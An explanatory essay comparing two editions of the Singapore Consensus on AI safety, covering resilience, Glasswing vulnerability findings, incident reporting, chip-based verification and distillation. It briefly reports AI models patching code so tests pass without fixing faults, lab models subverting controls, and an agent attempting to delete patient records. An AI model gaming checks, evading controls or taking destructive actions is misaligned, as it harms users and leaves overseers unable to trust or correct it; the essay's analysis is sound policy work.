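Resilience can limit the damage even when every safeguard has failed. In the earlier example of an agent that pays a false invoice, a bank that can reverse the payment reduces the loss. Bengio and colleagues propose similar preparation for larger threats. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and schools or public campaigns could teach people to recognise AI-generated scams.

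The new area combines existing topics with new ones:

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing content, models and computing hardware | Control | Societal resilience |
| Monitoring users | Control | Societal resilience |
| Verifying the identity of agents | Control | Societal resilience |
| Incident response | Control | Societal resilience |
| AI used inside laboratories | No separate heading | Societal resilience |
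| Institutions for agents | Mentioned briefly under control | Societal resilience, with a separate heading |

Much of the fourth area is therefore old material under a new name. The change still matters because the 2025 edition gave societal resilience only one paragraph, and a separate chapter makes it easier for governments and funders to see resilience as a field of research. However, the boundary between resilience and control is a little unclear. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as work at the ecosystem level, but a company that monitors its own users is controlling its own service.

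User monitoring also shows why these tools are hard to use well. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are planning attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of the attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so the company can't simply ban everyone flagged. Some of those flagged may be researchers testing the model for flaws. Attackers can also spread their requests across several accounts to avoid notice. The 2026 edition extends user monitoring to people the system may be harming psychologically, and banning them could be the wrong response.

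### Laboratories and agents

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can examine them. These models can help develop and safety-test their successors, so a fault in one might also affect later systems. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still lack even basic measures of how far AI has automated research. They propose tracking how companies divide research between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert instructions or controls, and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. They also suggest secure infrastructure that would let authorities see when internal uses cross regulatory thresholds.

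Agents increasingly deal with each other on behalf of different people, which is why researchers are working on institutions for them. If one agent buys goods from another and the goods never arrive, somebody has to establish which agents were involved, who was responsible for them and how to settle the dispute. Bengio and colleagues suggest reputation systems, forms of contract and mediation, and changes to market rules. Technical standards are most advanced for identifying agents. Ways to detect and remedy harmful behaviour are less mature, and some popular agents ignore the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors.

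A companion report to the 2026 edition gives more practical detail on agents. Its ten principles cover limiting agents' permissions, identifying agents and recording what they do, testing them before release and against attackers, keeping groups of agents stable, and making sure people can monitor, understand, interrupt and oversee them. The limited credential in the earlier bill-paying example applies the first principle. Some principles have more evidence behind them than others, and practices for groups of interacting agents are among the least developed. The companion report also divides responsibility among developers, cloud providers, open-source projects and the organisations that deploy agents, because none of them can make an agent safe alone.

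### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

Cybersecurity shows how hard resilience is to achieve. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This helps defenders only if someone checks each flaw, writes a fix and gets it installed before an attacker exploits the flaw.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help partners find flaws in important software with its models. By 2 November, it reported 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of the 7,349 findings in the project's public ledger. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276, of which the ledger listed 217 (about 4%) as fixed. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about another 4,866 and had yet to report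 the remaining 193.

The gap between findings and fixes is widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November but marked only 15 more as fixed.

These figures probably understate how much defenders have achieved. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the public ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck, a security company critical of Anthropic's claims, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. A large backlog therefore doesn't necessarily give criminals thousands of flaws they can exploit.

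Checking the backlog still takes people's time before repairs begin. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company had manually reviewed about 6,000, and named human capacity as the bottleneck. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves some of the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from the project and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

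AI could also repair the flaws, but it has been less reliable at this than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known attack route without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. Newer models may do better, and six difficult cases can't establish how often AI would fail on ordinary flaws. But a faulty repair can be worse than leaving the report open, since maintainers may mark the flaw as fixed and stop looking for it.

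## Areas of mutual interest: what competing developers and nations could share

Project Glasswing relies on one company telling others about the flaws it finds. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus suggest that AI companies and countries could share some of their safety work too, even with competitors, and call such work an area of mutual interest.

The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors have reason to share some safety knowledge, because an AI incident in one place can hurt everyone. Criminals who get help from one company's model can attack people in any country, and a widely reported disaster can turn the public against the whole industry. The 2026 edition compares this with nuclear energy and the space shuttle, where accidents set back progress worldwide. Some safety knowledge also gives its owner little competitive advantage, so a company that shares it loses little and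 reduces the risk of an incident that would hurt it too.

Even rival states have acted on this reasoning. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

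Song and colleagues write that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur, but this is true of some incidents and not all. Suppose an accident at a rival would cost a company $100 million through stricter rules and lost public trust, but also bring it $60 million from the rival's former customers. The company would lose $40 million overall, so it has a reason to help prevent the accident. If the new customers were worth $120 million, it would profit from the accident. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that spread far beyond the company responsible, such as a biological attack.

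Sharing knowledge also helps only if companies use it. According to the 2026 edition, researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do so.

### Self-interest and low risk

The edition by Song and colleagues defines areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers have a self-interest in sharing widely. The 2026 edition instead defines them as research and information that developers "have minimal downside risks in collaborating on".

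The new definition leaves out the reason to act. Two companies could swap technical glossaries at almost no risk, and nobody would be safer. It also excludes some cases that the old definition covers. For example, a company might discover a trick that defeats every chatbot's safeguards, including its own. Warning competitors would be embarrassing and might help them win customers, but the company could still prefer that to a serious attack. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition describes sharing as benefiting every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That description combines both ideas and would be a better definition than the old or the new one.

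The difference matters for incident reporting, which both editions count as an area of mutual interest. Suppose five companies each have one accident to report. A company that files a report loses 3 points through bad publicity and legal risk, and each of the other four gains a lesson worth 1 point. If all five report, each gains 4 points and loses 3, so everyone is better off than if nobody reported. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gains 4 points and loses nothing. Each company does 3 points better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, so none of them reports.

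Under these assumptions, incident reporting is good for the group but doesn't meet the 2025 definition, because no company gains by sharing its own report. A law requiring reports would solve the problem. A shared database open only to companies that contribute would also solve it, provided the others take part, because each company would then gain 1 point by reporting and nothing by staying out.

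### Boeing and Airbus

Both editions compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Song and colleagues add that aircraft manufacturers share accident data voluntarily.

Aviation safety also relies heavily on rules. The international convention on civil aviation requires the country where an airliner crashes to open an investigation, and allows the countries that designed and built the aircraft to take part. Airliners have to carry flight recorders, which investigators can use. If investigators find a dangerous fault, regulators can ground every aircraft of that type until the manufacturer fixes it.

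AI has no comparable international system. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that companies keep private. Countries would first need to agree on what counts as an AI incident, then decide which incidents to report, in how much detail and to whom. Investigators would also need good records of what an AI system did, and Song and colleagues list the infrastructure for keeping such logs as a subject for research.

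AI incidents can also be more dangerous to publicise than aviation incidents. A report about a cracked wing part is mainly useful to other manufacturers, but a report explaining how someone got a model to assist with a cyberattack would also help the next attacker. An AI reporting system would therefore have to restrict some of its reports, much as software companies often keep a flaw private until they have fixed it. The comparison with aviation is a good argument for building such a system, but it doesn't show that competitors would build one without government pressure.

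### The risks of cooperating with a rival

Both editions cite a paper by Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest. The paper came out in April 2025, shortly before the first edition, although the 2026 edition misprints the year as 2005. Yoshua Bengio and several other contributors to the Consensus helped write the paper, so it isn't independent support for the idea.

The paper is about rival countries rather than rival companies, and it examines the risks of cooperation while leaving the specific benefits of each research area to later work. It can therefore support the 2026 definition, which concerns risk, but it can't show that sharing a particular piece of research is in anyone's self-interest. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

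- Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere. Training on human feedback, for instance, made models more useful as well as safer.
- Cooperation might help a rival catch up.
- It might reveal secrets about other important technology. Estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- A rival might use the cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly developed software.

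They then apply these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Why cooperation might be safe | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or data centres | It can be limited to confirming what both sides have already declared | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a backdoor lets a rival fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Countries steer standards to favour their own companies | Less challenging |
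| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | General testing software reveals little | A partner uses shared computers to build harmful systems, or tampers with them | More challenging, but not ruled out |
| Evaluations: methods for testing AI | Testing a model doesn't directly improve it | Test methods help a rival improve its models; joint tests expose sensitive information | More challenging, but not ruled out |

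These judgements are based on examples and general reasoning, and the differences within an area can be larger than those between areas. For example, two countries could jointly test how often models make false or biased statements without revealing much, but a joint test of hacking ability might expose what each side knows about cyberattacks.

### What each edition marks

Both editions label some of their research topics as areas of mutual interest. The 2026 edition labels more of them:

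| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing dangerous capabilities | Some of it | Yes |
| Recording and reporting incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewing companies' risk-management frameworks | Yes | No |
| Filters for harmful training data | No | Yes |
| Managing the risks of open-weight models | No | Yes |
| Hardware-enabled verification | No | Yes |
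| Standards for AI agents | No | Yes |

Song and colleagues say in their introduction that areas of mutual interest span all three chapters. They also say that they don't label every example, but they label none in the chapter on development. A likely reason is that many ways of making a model more reliable also make it a better product, so companies would rather keep them secret.

Data filters are an exception, and probably the strongest addition in the 2026 edition. They are easy to share, and a company that gives away a filter that removes sexual abuse material or bioweapon instructions does not give up anything that attracts customers.

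The case for cooperation is weaker for open-weight models. Everyone has an interest in preventing their misuse, since they spread across borders and no single developer can control them. But the burden of preventing it is uneven. For example, a rule might require that before releasing a model's weights, developers test whether someone could retrain it to cause harm. This would affect companies that publish weights much more than companies that only sell access.

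### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Two countries might agree to report their largest training runs, but neither would want the other's inspectors to read its code. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are tools built into computer chips, could let each country check that the other is complying without reading its code.

Song and colleagues describe these tools mainly as a way for companies that provide computing power to find out who is running what on their chips. The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on privacy. The provider would learn nothing about a customer's work unless the customer chose to share an attestation, a signed statement from the chip.

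In a typical design, a protected part of the chip contains a secret key. The chip records facts about a job, such as how long it ran and a digital fingerprint of the software, and signs the record with the key. An inspector can use the matching public key to check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. The inspector doesn't need to see the training data, the code or the model's parameters.

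Suppose an agreement requires an outside review of any training run that uses more than 10 million chip-hours. A company presents signed records from 5,000 chips that each ran for 1,600 hours, a total of 8 million chip-hours. The inspector can confirm that figure while learning almost nothing else. But if the company also used 2,000 undeclared chips for the same length of time, the true total is 11.2 million, and the company has broken the agreement even though every signature is genuine. Inspectors therefore need to know how many chips the company has, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

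Arms control offers a precedent for limiting what inspectors learn. The Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

According to both editions, researchers still need to make the tools efficient and build them into existing computing infrastructure. The chips would also have to resist tampering by their owners, who can take them apart in private. Countries that develop the tools together might have to share sensitive details of their hardware, although some proposed designs work independently of the AI chip.

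Each side also has to trust the chips. A manufacturer that secretly kept copies of the keys could forge records, and a country that helped develop the system could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would make hidden flaws in the design easier to find, but someone would still have to check that the factory built the chips as designed.

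### What competitors will want to keep

Some safety research is valuable to competitors for reasons other than safety. Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. The 2026 edition calls better evaluations of these capabilities a shared global interest but does not repeat the warning.

The warning is justified, because a good testing method can also improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step". Testers can use it to find out how capable a model really is, but it also improves performance on many tasks, and developers have built it into some products. A company could avoid this problem by sharing the result without the method. For example, it could warn others that its new model gives substantial help with cyberattacks without explaining how its testers got the model to do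 so.

Interests conflict more directly over distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might send a competitor's chatbot millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Song and colleagues point out that distillation has legitimate uses, such as making a smaller and cheaper version of a model. But it can also copy the abilities of a closed model, and attackers can use the copy to develop attacks on the original. Known defences don't prevent large-scale copying without making the original model much worse. The 2025 edition lists better defences as a research priority, but the 2026 edition has no section on them.

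Such defences protect one competitor from another, so a company that benefits from copying has little reason to help develop them. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An Alibaba employee contributed to the 2026 edition alongside staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so people on both sides of this dispute can agree on research priorities, but their companies seem less likely to give each other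 access to their models for joint testing.

Competition law is another obstacle, at least in the United States. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

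The suit is about slowing development rather than sharing safety research, but the two can overlap. Companies can tell each other about accidents without restricting what anyone sells, but if they all agree to delay releases above a certain risk threshold, they are coordinating when products reach the market. So although shared thresholds look easy in Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, which concerns governments, they could be among the riskier things for companies to agree on. Clear guidance from regulators would help companies tell the difference.

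### Proposals and practice

Singapore has been promoting shared incident reporting, partly because it depends on AI from abroad. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that countries may come to rely on systems they can't fully inspect, which would leave policymakers with little insight when something goes wrong.

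In September 2026, Singapore joined the European Commission and 21 other countries in a declaration calling for control of frontier AI models. That month, Tan Kiat How, a senior Singaporean official, told a forum on ties with China that countries need communication channels that stay open even when competition is intense. Lee reports in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) that Tan also wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate models and when to require extra safeguards, without having to adopt the same regulations.

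Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more specific proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of incidents, decide what information to share and find a secure way to exchange it. They would consider a wider system only after learning what works.

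Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also see failures. The pilot could therefore cover near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting rules. For example, a hospital's AI agent might try to delete patient records and fail only because it lacks permission. Nobody would be harmed, but another hospital that gives the same agent broader permissions would want to know about the attempt.

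The pilot would be voluntary. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but set no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge goes further than Wong's proposal in that it includes companies that build the models. A working system would still need rules on what counts as serious, who receives a warning and how quickly.

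Other efforts overlap with these. dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a discussion in which Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop and mentioned an emerging international reporting framework. Wong wants countries to build on existing work, which makes sense because a company that had to report the same accident in several formats would have another reason to report as little as possible.

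Some cooperation already happens on a smaller scale. Bucknall and colleagues describe joint tests by the British and American government AI institutes, and a pilot test in which an international network of such institutes used software from Britain and Singapore. The tests show that governments can work together, but Britain and the United States are allies. OpenAI has begun to disclose concerning behaviour by its models and published six reports in September, according to AsiaOne. It made these disclosures on its own, so competitors can learn from them without publishing anything in return.

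The clearest example of competitors cooperating is in payments, where Lee reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working with Singapore's central bank on common ways to identify and trust AI agents across their networks. This work is close to the agent standards that the 2026 edition labels an area of mutual interest. The companies also have a commercial reason to take part, since an agent that every network recognises can make more purchases. A company that files an incident report gets no such direct reward.
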